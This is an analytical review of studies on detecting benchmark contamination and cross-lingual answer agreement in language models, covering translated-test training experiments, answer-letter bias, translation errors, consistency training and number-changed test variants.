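If models can carry memorised answers from one language into another, training a model on test items should make its answers match more often across languages. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Chaymaa Abbas, Nour Shammaa and Mariette Awad tested this by training models on Arabic translations of English tests. They treated high agreement as a possible sign of contamination, whereas Ohmer and colleagues treated it as a sign of understanding.

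### Training on Arabic test items

The team used four small open models: a Llama and a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters each, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and a Mistral model. They trained copies of each on 10%, 50% or 100% of the Arabic test items and compared them with a copy trained on none of them. The items came from MMLU and from XQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a passage. They call this training a proxy for contamination, since real leaks usually happen during pretraining.

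The copies without Arabic training may also have been contaminated, because English MMLU had been public for years when the developers trained these models. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional exposure.

The team first tested whether detectors designed for English could detect the Arabic training. One of them, Min-K%++, measures how well a model predicts the least predictable words of a text. Its score is how often it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so chance would give 0.5. On MMLU it scored between 0.33 and 0.44. For Mistral, detection worsened with more exposure, from 0.444 at 10% to 0.396 at 100%. The team had no run without exposure for comparison, so the low scores may come from differences between the two sets of text. Meanwhile, accuracy on the English MMLU rose, as it mostly did when Yao and colleagues trained models on translated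 tests.

Abbas and colleagues therefore propose a different diagnostic, Translation-Aware Contamination Detection (TACD). It puts each multiple-choice item to the model in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and produces two figures:

- Agreement here means the same answer in all three languages, for which guessing among four options would give 1/16, or 0.0625.
- Index recall is the share of items on which the model chooses the letter that the correct answer had before the shuffle. If the answer was originally C and the shuffle moves it to A, a model that has memorised "C" will still choose C. A guessing model would score 0.25.

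### How agreement changed

The study's revised version, from October 2026, gives these results for three of the models.

| Model | Agreement before exposure | Agreement after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.274 | 0.851 |
| Qwen | 0.090 | 0.799 at 50%, 0.490 at 100% |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.305 |

Gemma's agreement tripled, although the added training was only in Arabic and two of the three test languages were English and French. Mistral's barely changed. Qwen's rose almost ninefold, then fell by more than a third when the team doubled the exposure, which suggests that agreement does not measure how much of the test a model has seen.

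Qwen's starting average of 0.090 is also unreliable. Its standard deviation is 0.117, so the repeated runs must have given very different results. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, although 0.799 is far above any plausible starting value.

The authors compare these figures with 1/16 and report that agreement is well above it. But 1/16 is the right baseline only for a model that guesses, and Gemma and Mistral were already far above it before the Arabic training. There is also no obvious threshold that separates exposed models from unexposed ones, since Mistral's agreement after exposure (0.305) is close to Gemma's before it (0.274).

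### What accuracy can explain

The paper doesn't compare agreement with the level that each model's accuracy would predict, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Mistral's English accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.690. Suppose that it was equally accurate in Arabic and French, that its answers were independent, and that its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The expected agreement is then:

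before exposure: 0.577³ + 0.423³ ÷ 9 = 0.20

after exposure: 0.690³ + 0.310³ ÷ 9 = 0.33

The next table compares these values with the actual results and adds the same calculation for Gemma after exposure.

| Model | English MMLU accuracy | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before exposure | 0.577 | 0.20 | 0.239 |
| Mistral after exposure | 0.690 | 0.33 | 0.305 |
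| Gemma after exposure | 0.284 | 0.06 | 0.851 |

Mistral's agreement rose by about 0.07, less than the 0.13 expected from higher accuracy alone, so accuracy could account for the whole change. Han and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to be more consistent across languages.

Mistral was probably less accurate in Arabic and French than in English, at least before the training. If it was ten points less accurate in both languages throughout, the expected agreement falls to 0.14 before training and 0.25 after. Its actual agreement is then above the baseline both times, but still rises by less than the predicted 0.10. Training on the Arabic items probably raised Arabic accuracy most, which would increase the predicted rise further.

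Contamination may still have caused Mistral's rise indirectly. If the model memorised correct answers from the Arabic items and used them in English, its accuracy would go up, which would raise its agreement. But then the agreement figure adds nothing to the accuracy figure, and better general skill at answering such questions would also raise both.

Gemma, by contrast, got only 28.4% of the English items right but gave matching answers in all three languages on 85.1% of items. At least 56.7% of all items therefore had matching answers that were wrong in English.

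This assumes that the accuracy test and the agreement test are comparable, but they may differ in their prompts, the order of the options or how the team read the answers. The difference would have to be large to change the conclusion, because Gemma would need an English accuracy of at least 43% in the agreement test for most of its matching answers to be correct.

Recall of the correct answers can't explain so many errors. If Gemma had learned the answers in Arabic and could use them in English, it would have scored much higher than 28.4%, which is only slightly above guessing. Reasoning doesn't explain the result either, because a model that worked out the answers would also get more of them right.

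If Qwen's answers in different languages were independent, it would need to be about 93% accurate in every language for them to agree 79.9% of the time. That is very unlikely for such a small model trained on only half of the items, so Qwen probably repeated the same errors across languages more often than chance would explain.

### A model that always chooses the same letter

The simplest pattern that would produce such errors is choosing the same letter, such as A, for every question. The clearest case is in the first version of the Arabic study, from January 2026, which covered three models.

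| Model | Agreement at 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% exposure | Index recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.001, 0.107, 0.176, 0.171 | 0.139 to 0.222 |
| Qwen | 1.000 at every level | 0.229 at every level |
| Gemma | 0.278, 0.348, 0.449, 0.634 | 0.239 to 0.244 |

Qwen's answers matched on every item, with or without exposure. The paper notes that the model was hardly responding to the questions and calls this a "collapse".

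Qwen almost certainly answered A to every question. A model that always answers A will choose the original letter of the correct answer whenever that letter was A, however the options are shuffled, so its index recall will equal the share of questions whose correct answer was originally A. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the correct answer in MMLU is A for 22.95% of questions, B for 24.65%, C for 25.51% and D for 26.88%. Qwen's index recall of 0.229 matches only the share for A.

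An index recall near 0.25 therefore can't rule out that a model always picks the same letter, although it is evidence against the model having memorised the original letters. It also can't distinguish good models from bad ones. A model that answers every question correctly will score about 0.25, because a random shuffle leaves the correct answer at its original letter a quarter of the time.

Gemma's results in the revised version don't require such a complete collapse. Suppose that a model chooses the same letter on 83% of items in every language, and that this letter is correct a quarter of the time. On the other 17%, it answers independently in each language and is right 45% of the time. Its accuracy and agreement, if the researchers compare letters and use one order of options for every language, are:

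accuracy = 0.83 × 0.25 + 0.17 × 0.45 = 0.284

agreement = 0.83 + 0.17 × (0.45³ + 0.55³ ÷ 9) = 0.85

These percentages show that a habit and a little ability are enough to reproduce both of Gemma's figures without any memory of the test. They were invented to fit, so they don't prove that Gemma behaved this way.

Other experiments make a letter habit plausible in models of this size. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in the Arabic study. They moved the correct answer to the same letter on every MMLU question and compared the scores for each letter. With five solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was at B than when it was at A. Without examples, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 points, and asking the model to think step by step reduced it to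 5.1. Changing the prompt can therefore create or remove most of the habit, which may help explain why Qwen's agreement before exposure was 1.000 in the first version of the Arabic study and 0.090 in the revised one.

A model's preference for certain answer letters can also vary with language. With step-by-step prompts, Li and colleagues measured a gap of 5.1 points for Qwen in English, 12.8 in Arabic and 20.1 in Spanish. If a model prefers A in English but B in Arabic, its answers will agree less often. This could explain why Llama's agreement before exposure was 0.001, which is far too low for a model that is guessing. Alternatively, Llama may often have failed to answer with a letter, and the scoring program may have counted those responses as mismatches.

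Further training can create or change a model's preference for particular answer letters. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 64 ten-option questions, rewarding it based on whether its answers matched one another. When the model collapsed onto a single answer for each question, it mostly chose the same letter across questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that training on two-option questions made Qwen and Llama models favour A and B even when they had ten options, while training on ten-option questions evened out their choices. Neither experiment used leaked test items.

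This explanation is much less likely for today's strongest models. Li and colleagues found that the position of the correct option has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

### Were the options in the same order?

Whether a model's habit of favouring one answer letter raises agreement depends on how the researchers shuffled the options and compared the answers. The table shows the agreement across three languages that a model would have if it always found the correct option, and if it always answered A.

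| Order of the options | What the researchers compare | Always correct | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every language | Letters or option content | 100% | 100% |
| Different in each language | Letters | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different in each language | Option content | 100% | 6.25% |

Only the design in the last row ranks the model that understands the questions above the model that answers from habit. The design in the middle row ranks them the other way round, because the correct option has a different letter each time.

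Abbas and colleagues describe a random shuffle for each "language view", which suggests that the options appeared in a different order in each language. But they don't say whether the three language versions of an item shared an order, or whether they converted the answer letters back into options before comparing them. Qwen's perfect agreement in the first version rules out the use of different orders with converted letters in that version, since a model that always answers A would then have scored about 0.06.

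Gemma's 0.851 has a different meaning under each design:

- With a shared order, Gemma may have been choosing by letter or by content.
- If the researchers compared letters under different orders, Gemma must have been choosing mostly by letter. A memory for the original letters could produce such matches too, but index recall would then be high.
- If they compared content under different orders, a fixed letter can't be the explanation. Gemma must then have chosen the same wrong option in all three languages on more than half of the items. It might have done so by always taking the longest option, for example.

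*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a test that would help to settle this. The model answers each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that every option appears once at each letter. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content in different rotations. A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100%, because A stands for a different option each time. The test doesn't need the correct answers, and researchers could run it separately in English, Arabic and French. If Gemma behaved like the invented model above, its flip rate would be at least 83%.

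Across 41 models and 12 tests, Ok and colleagues found that less accurate models changed their answers much more often (rank correlation −0.95). Gemma's accuracy was 28.4%, so we would expect it to have a high flip rate. This makes it more likely that Gemma chose by letter than that it consistently preferred particular wrong options. A low flip rate would show only that Gemma's choices were stable, since a model can choose the same wrong option in every rotation.

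### More exposure also meant more training

The experiment has three further limits. First, the models with more exposure also had more training. A model trained on all the Arabic items had more practice with Arabic and with multiple-choice questions than one trained on 10% of them, and more opportunity to pick up a habit, apart from anything it memorised.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes such practice from contamination. It uses "training on the test task" for methods that prepare a model for a type of test without giving it the test items, and shows that such training distorts comparisons between models. This may have happened with Llama in the first version of the Arabic study. Its agreement rose from 0.001 to 0.107 at the lowest level of exposure, and much of that rise could have come from simply learning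 to answer with one of four letters. To separate this effect from contamination, the Arabic study would need another copy of each model, trained for just as long on Arabic questions that aren't in the test.

The second limit is that the team set no test items aside as a control. If the researchers recorded which items they used in the runs with 10% and 50% exposure, those runs might still allow a partial comparison of the same model's results on items it trained on and items it didn't. This comparison isn't possible at 100% exposure because the model trained on every item.

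Finally, the authors did not separate agreement on correct answers from agreement on errors. Gemma's accuracy is low enough to calculate a minimum number of matching errors, but Mistral's accuracy after exposure is not. Mistral gave matching answers on 30.5% of items. In English it was right on 69% of items and wrong on 31%, so the matching answers could all have been correct or all have been errors. Counting the correct and incorrect matches would narrow down the causes considerably, because most matches should be correct if the model recalled answers from its training data, but only about a quarter if it chose the same letter regardless of the question.

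Despite these limits, the results still show that training a model on test items can greatly change how often its answers match across languages. Gemma's rise from 0.274 to 0.851 is too large to dismiss, and the same material affected the models very differently. But the increase could come from memorised answers, practice with the format or a preference for one letter, and the agreement figure can't distinguish between these causes. In the first version of the study, Gemma reached 0.634 after training on every Arabic item, while Qwen scored 1.000 without training on any.

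## What does disagreement across languages show?

Mismatched answers may be a sign of memorisation if matching answers are a sign of reasoning. A fact is the same in every language, so a model that gives different answers in different languages may be repeating what it learned from text in each one.

*Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (Arora, Merugu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The researchers wrote roughly 32,000 questions and answers about 2,063 invented people, places and things, then trained XGLM-4.5B, an open model, on each fact in only one language. When they asked about the same fact in another language, the two answers contradicted each other between 57% and 75% of the time. English and German conflicted least. Hindi in its usual script and Hindi in Latin letters conflicted 72% of the time, so a change of script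 alone could keep the model from recalling what it had learned. The model could not have worked out these invented facts by reasoning, so the disagreement must come from memory that failed to carry over from one language or script to another.

This shows that memorisation can cause disagreement, but other things cause it too, so disagreement doesn't imply memorisation. GPT-3.5's answers differed most often on sums of random numbers, which it had probably never memorised. Memorised answers can also carry over between languages and produce agreement.

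Researchers still draw this inference. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2, a mostly English model, on multiple-choice questions about facts in 12 languages. Its accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages rose only from 1.7% to 1.8%. They call this "the signature of per-language memorisation" of the question format. They may be right, since a less demanding measure of consistency also stayed flat. However, a model that gets fewer than half of the questions right will rarely get the same one right in all 12 languages, so a small gain in accuracy could hardly have raised that share. The same training did make Qwen 2.5, a more multilingual model, more consistent.

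### Faulty translations and faulty scoring

Disagreement across languages sometimes comes from errors in the test questions or the scoring rather than from the model. Peter and colleagues measured how much of the gap between languages on MGSM came from mistranslated questions and how much from the program that extracts the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Original test | New script only | Corrected questions only | Both |
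|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |

The two faults mattered about equally in French. In Bengali, Gemma often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which the old script couldn't read, so more than 40 points of apparent failure did not come from arithmetic errors.

Disagreement across languages can be evidence of reasoning when a translation error changes the question. One German problem asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the English asked how many were not. Another had a seller round prices up instead of to the nearest dollar. A model that works from the German text should give a different answer from the English one on these problems, whereas a model that had memorised the English answer would repeat it. GPT-5 missed 16 German problems before the corrections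 and one afterwards. The whole gain came from the corrected questions, although clarifications to the English originals may account for about five of the 15 problems.

The corrected test probably understates the remaining gap between languages slightly. The team retranslated questions that most strong models failed, then tried again if models couldn't solve the new version. This may have made a few questions easier, and translation errors that didn't cause models to fail may remain. Weaker models still showed a clear gap. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili on the corrected test.

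Machine translation doesn't necessarily make results worse. Sapenov and Savelka put their 25 PISA questions through Google Translate and compared the results with those from the official translations. They asked each question five times in each of 43 languages.

| Model and setting | Official translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 95.7% | 96.1% |
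| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 78.9% | 79.8% |

The models may have seen the official wording in training, but it gave them no advantage, though they could still have recognised the gist. With only 25 questions, one bad translation can lower a language's score by four percentage points, which would barely show in an average over 43 languages.

A translation error matters only if it changes the answer, and a single wrong word can do that. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, had AI agents carry out tasks in a simulated phone with its own emails and calendar, machine-translated into ten languages. One task concerned events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all three attempts in English and Indonesian, and failed all three in each of the other languages.

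The team then had AI reviewers compare Claude's failed runs with successful English ones. They attributed 55% of the gap between English and the other languages to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the scoring. Human annotators agreed with the reviewers on 128 of 140 sampled cases. Repeated attempts turned out to be very informative:

| Result in the other language | Translation | Scoring | Model |
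|---|---|---|---|
| Failed every attempt | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Succeeded on some attempts | 12% | 13% | 75% |

A mistranslated task has the same flaw on every attempt, whereas a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A researcher who studies only the most consistent disagreements will therefore blame translation too often.

### Misunderstanding or weaker reasoning?

A model that reasons in English can fail when it translates the question, solves it or writes the answer in the original language. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested which of these stages fails. They started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question to prevent translation errors. To avoid errors in writing the answer, they took it from the reasoning instead of the final response. The table shows the accuracy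 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 125 fairly easy maths problems per language.

| Language | No help | English translation supplied | Answer taken from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Japanese | 85.3% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 70.9% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 31.7% |

Almost no errors came from writing out the answer. In Swahili, most came from misunderstanding the question. In one Swahili transcript, the model wrote "This is confusing" about a problem involving oranges, then ignored the fact that one of the oranges had gone bad.

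The two forms of help can overlap, so Kang and colleagues averaged the gain from each one on its own and its gain when the other was already in place:

understanding = ½ × [(translation − no help) + (both − answer from reasoning)]

With both forms of help, the Swahili score was 90.1%. Understanding therefore accounts for ½ × (58.7 + 58.4), or about 58.6 points of the 67.2-point gap with English. The same calculation gives 2.3 points for writing the answer. The team attributed the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning, which it could not test directly. In German, where the gap is only 8.5 points, understanding accounts for about 1.9 points and reasoning for the rest.

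The figure for understanding could also reflect two other causes. The first is faulty translation, since a correct English version repairs that too. Some of these problems also appear in MGSM, so this probably happened occasionally. It can't explain much of the Swahili result, though, because correcting MGSM raised GPT-5's Swahili score by only 3.2 points.

The second explanation, recall triggered by the English wording, is harder to dismiss. On the hardest problems, taken from competitions, the translation raised Swahili accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% in English, but past competition problems are also public, so the model may have recalled them. Kang and colleagues have separate evidence for their own explanation, poor understanding. Across five models and ten languages, maths performance closely tracked how well a model translated unrelated sentences into English (a correlation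 of 0.95). Poor understanding is therefore very likely a major cause, but only tests on new problems could show how much recall contributed.

Reasoning seems to matter more when the information is in several languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining facts from two documents, one or both of which may be in a different language from the question. Accuracy mostly fell when the languages differed. The main errors were wrong facts and imprecise answers, while mistranslated final answers were less common. The paper attributes the fall mainly to faulty reasoning, but a model that misread a document would also get a fact wrong. Questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian also led to more answers in the wrong language.

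### When the answers should differ

The correct answer to some questions depends on the country. A model could reasonably give the legal drinking age as 21 in English and 20 in Japanese, although 18 would be right for someone in London. Qi and colleagues give the example of tipping in a restaurant, which is expected in some countries but not in Japan.

Medicine is more contentious. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, describe two camps. One holds that medical answers should rest on scientific evidence and be the same in every language. A drug works the same way whether a patient asks about it in Hindi or English, and a worse answer in Hindi could seriously harm the patient. Researchers usually build multilingual medical tests on this view, often without defending it, by translating the questions and keeping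 the original answers.

The other camp points out that good medical advice depends partly on where the patient lives. American osteoporosis guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with around 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and sex. Both draw on the same international research. Dey and colleagues (2025), whom Bui and colleagues cite, found that dietary advice for Indian women lost marks on a standard medical test because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

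Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which position they preferred. About 81% of the anthropologists wanted answers to adapt to culture. Specialists in language technology leaned towards consistency (61%). Medical professionals were almost evenly split (54% for consistency), with support for consistency ranging from 65% in Germany to 43% in the United States. The survey forced a choice between two broad positions, so we can't tell which kinds of question people had in mind. Neither camp has tested which approach helps patients make better decisions.

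Language is a poor guide to location. A question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico. The simplest solution for a test of agreement is to name the country in the question. The German osteoporosis guidelines are the same whether someone asks about them in German or Spanish, so any remaining disagreement needs another explanation. If the question doesn't name a country, different answers may be appropriate, even if the model is repeating what it memorised from local text.

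### Training models to agree

The training method in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, which rewards a model for matching answers across languages, needs no answer key. The model translates 1,000 English maths problems into other languages and answers each version 32 times. In the main version of the method, all the answers to a problem go into one pool, and each answer earns a reward that depends on how common it is:

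reward = ln(share of the pooled answers that match this one)

Suppose 60% of the answers to the duck problem are 18 and 10% are 26. An answer of 18 scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, and an answer of 26 scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, so the model learns to answer 18 more often. If the percentages were swapped, it would learn to answer 26 more often.

The method works well when the most common answer is usually right. Average accuracy on MGSM rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 55.2% to 76.9% for one with 14 billion. Some scores fell, including the 7-billion-parameter model's Swahili score, which went from 19.8% to 17.6%. The reward does not depend on how the model reached an answer. If a model has memorised an answer in several languages and that answer is the most common in the pool, the training will spread it to the other languages.

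Figures from von Rad and colleagues show how many mistakes such training can spread. They tested direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which trains a model to rank possible answers in the same order in every language, again without an answer key.

| | Right in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before DCO | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| OLMo 2, after DCO | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, before DCO | 5.3% | 1.7% |
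| Qwen 2.5, after DCO | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Correct matches across languages increased more than wrong ones, so the training helped. But OLMo's shared errors also nearly tripled, and these are not a sign of a common understanding.

In September 2026, Qi and colleagues published a comparison of four such methods on three models and three tests. DCO was the most reliable and raised consistency in every combination. Accuracy usually rose too, but when they trained Gemma 3 on pairs of languages for MMMLU, its RankC score rose by 12.1 points while its accuracy fell by 0.4. A method that trains the model towards the majority answer across languages produced much smaller gains, partly because that answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time.

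The improvements transferred only weakly to other tests. Training on factual questions with written answers barely changed consistency on MMMLU. DCO training on common-sense questions with lettered options raised it by 4 to 7 points, probably because MMMLU also uses lettered options. If the training had given the models a more unified store of knowledge, the gains should have depended less on the answer format.

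Qi and colleagues also checked whether the training erased legitimate differences. On multiple-choice questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or Persian, accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. On open-ended questions about everyday life, it fell by up to 4.3 points in languages other than English, so the training may risk erasing some of these differences when the model has to infer the country from the language.

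High agreement after such training is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answers, so developers could help by publishing agreement figures from before the training and from tasks in a different format.

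## Do models recompute the answer when the question is changed?

Translating or paraphrasing a question doesn't change its answer, so neither can show whether a model works out the answer or has memorised it. Changing a number in the question usually can, as the duck problem shows in two languages.

| First sentence | Model that works it out | Model that recalls the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | 18 | 18 |
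| Janets Enten legen 16 Eier pro Tag. | 18 | 18 |
| Every day, Janet gets 16 eggs from her ducks. | 18 | 18 |
| Janet's ducks lay 17 eggs per day. | 20 | 18 |
| Janets Enten legen 17 Eier pro Tag. | 20 | 18 |

When the question is changed to 17 eggs, each model still gives the same answer in English and German. We can distinguish the two models by comparing their answers with the new correct answer, but not by checking whether each model's answers agree across languages.

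### Changing one number in 11 languages

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses a test of this kind on MGSM to check whether three DeepSeek models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, calculated or remembered the answers they gave without written reasoning. For each model and language, the test includes only the problems that the model had solved without written reasoning at least once in ten attempts.

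A program then changed one number in each problem. It added 1 to a 0, 1 or 2, and 1 or 2 to a larger whole number, but did not change years, fractions or ordinals such as "3rd". In the English duck problem, where only the 16 and the $2 appear as digits, this would change the 16 eggs to 17 or 18, or the $2 price to $3. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each problem in the same language while keeping every number.

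The models answered each new version ten times, with and without written reasoning. The table shows the share of problems on which at least one of the ten answers matched the answer to the original problem. That answer is still correct after a paraphrase but wrong after most changes to the numbers.

| Model and language | Number changed, no reasoning | Number changed, with reasoning | Paraphrased, no reasoning | Paraphrased, with reasoning |
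|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 32B, Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| 32B, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |
| 7B, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 7B, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |

The team concludes that models show some memorisation but "largely recompute solutions". The 32B model's English results with written reasoning fit this conclusion well. It gave the original answer to 99% of the paraphrased problems, where that answer was still correct, but to only 20% of the problems with a new number.

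The 7B model's Swahili results don't fit the pattern. Without written reasoning, it gave the original answer slightly more often after a number change (52%) than after a paraphrase (45%), so changing the number had no visible effect. With written reasoning, it gave the original answer after 19% of number changes. That drop could reflect recomputation, but the model also got only 35% of the paraphrased problems right with written reasoning, so it may just have been getting most problems wrong. These percentages are probably based on few problems, because the model could solve little of MGSM in Swahili.

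### Why an old answer can come back

An old answer after a number change isn't always a memory. Ten attempts give a model many chances to produce it by accident. If each attempt has probability *q* of giving the old answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)^10

With *q* at 4%, this comes to 34%, about the same as the 32B model's English result without reasoning. The model would also get that result if it gave the old answer all ten times on a third of the problems and never on the rest. The old answer could therefore make up anywhere from 3.2% to 32% of its responses.

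Some changes also leave the correct answer the same. For example, a school that needs three 50-seat buses for 120 pupils still needs three for 122. The team gave the original and changed problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which repeated its original answer on 4% to 16% of them, depending on the language and the set of problems. They estimate that about 10% of the changes did not affect the answer, so they describe their results as an upper bound on memorisation. Japanese had the highest repeat rates, at 15% to 16%, which may explain part of its high figures in the table. Gemini might also have been recalling MGSM answers, in which case the true share of changes that did not affect the answer is lower.

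A model can also reach the old answer by making a mistake. If it works out the 17-egg problem but counts nine eggs for sale instead of ten, it will answer 18. Such coincidences are more likely when the numbers change only slightly or the answer is small. In MGSM, 38 of the 250 answers have a single digit.

All of this suggests that the models recalled fewer answers than the table implies. But the old-answer rate can also miss memorised answers, so it is not a true upper bound on how many original answers a model had memorised. The program changed the questions without producing a new answer key, so the team counted old answers instead of new correct ones, and a model that doesn't give the old answer hasn't necessarily found the new one. For example, a model that had memorised the duck problem might recognise it by its 16 and its $2, fail to recognise it with 17 eggs, and guess. It would then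 appear to have recomputed the answer.

Success on the paraphrases doesn't show that a model calculates, because a model that remembered the gist of a problem could also answer them. We would expect a model that calculates to do well on paraphrases and rarely repeat the old answer after a number change, but we would expect the same of a model whose memories depend on the numbers. To distinguish them, researchers need to know how often the model gets the changed problem right.

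### Templates that supply the new answer

A template replaces the numbers in a problem with variables and includes a formula for the answer. For the duck problem, the formula would be:

income = (eggs laid − eggs eaten − eggs baked) × price

Researchers can then generate as many versions as they like and mark each one automatically. An English test called GSM-Symbolic introduced this approach for GSM8K, and *MGSM-Pro* extends it to nine languages, including Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. *MGSM-Pro* turns 248 of the 250 MGSM problems into templates, with translations checked by native speakers, and tests each model on five sets of new numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original problems and on versions with new numbers.

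| Model | English, original | English, new numbers | Nine languages, original | Nine languages, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 87.7 | 58.9 | 55.6 |

The models were still right most of the time in English, and they are very unlikely to have memorised the answers to these versions. This is much better evidence that they calculate than their not giving an old answer. The result also holds in some languages with far less training text, such as Swahili, where Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 93.0% with new numbers.

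The falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. Remembered answers could have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's original English score by up to about 14 points, but accuracy may also have fallen because the new numbers are harder to work with. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) raises this objection to number changes in general, since they alter a problem's mathematical constraints as well as its answer. Random replacement may also remove the convenient numbers that school problems often have.

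The types of mistakes models made give some support to this explanation. *MGSM-Pro* used GPT-5.4 to classify errors on the new versions, allowing more than one type per problem. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of problems, logic errors on 4.8% and language misunderstandings on 0.8%. When it failed, therefore, it had usually set the problem up correctly and then miscalculated. In Twi, it misunderstood the language on 39.2% of problems and made arithmetic errors on only 10.8%. But a model with weak arithmetic that had memorised the results of the original calculations would also miscalculate when the numbers changed. We would need the same breakdown for the original problems to tell how much of the fall in accuracy came from harder sums.

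Enevoldsen and colleagues found a smaller effect with 100 templates in 15 languages and 20 new versions of each. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 percentage points lower on the new versions than on the originals. The gap was 1.7 points in English, where the margin of error includes zero, and 5.5 points in Russian. The size of the gap was unrelated to how much text is online in a language.

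The gap was smallest in English, where the problems have been public for longest. If memory of the English originals were the main cause, the gap should probably have been largest there. The team had also made its own translations, with local names, currencies and units, which should have made the originals harder to recognise outside English and reduced the gap in those languages. Memory of the published problems is therefore unlikely to explain why the gap was larger in Russian. Grammar may be a cause, because Russian nouns take different endings after different numbers, so changing the numbers in a template is more likely to produce an awkward sentence.

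Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't always lower accuracy. *GeoLaux* (2025), a newer geometry test, reports a similar check on 159 problems, in which human reviewers confirmed that only the numbers differed. The models almost never gave the old answer, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that changing the numbers in itself confuses models, although the effect may differ between geometry problems and problems about eggs and money.

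### Puzzles in disguise

Some tests change a question's appearance so much that a remembered answer would be useless. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the student has to work out the grammar and use it to translate new sentences.

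The researchers replaced letters in the unfamiliar language according to rules they wrote for each problem. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel before it. The vowels work in pairs, such as *e* with *i* and *o* with *u*. A random swap would break up the pairs and could make the puzzle unsolvable, so they exchanged only whole pairs. The solution steps stay the same, but the correct answer has different letters.

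The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the top score on the disguised versions was 48%, by GPT-5. On the harder problems, scores fell more when the language had many speakers, dropping by an average of 59 points for a Japanese problem and 57 for an Italian one. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to answer without the information needed to solve the problems. It still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it correctly translated a sentence into Welsh using its existing knowledge of the language.

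That example also shows why a lower score on a disguised problem isn't proof of contamination. A model that knows Welsh can solve the original puzzle without having seen it before. Khouja and colleagues also tested some models on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online and found a similar fall in scores, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

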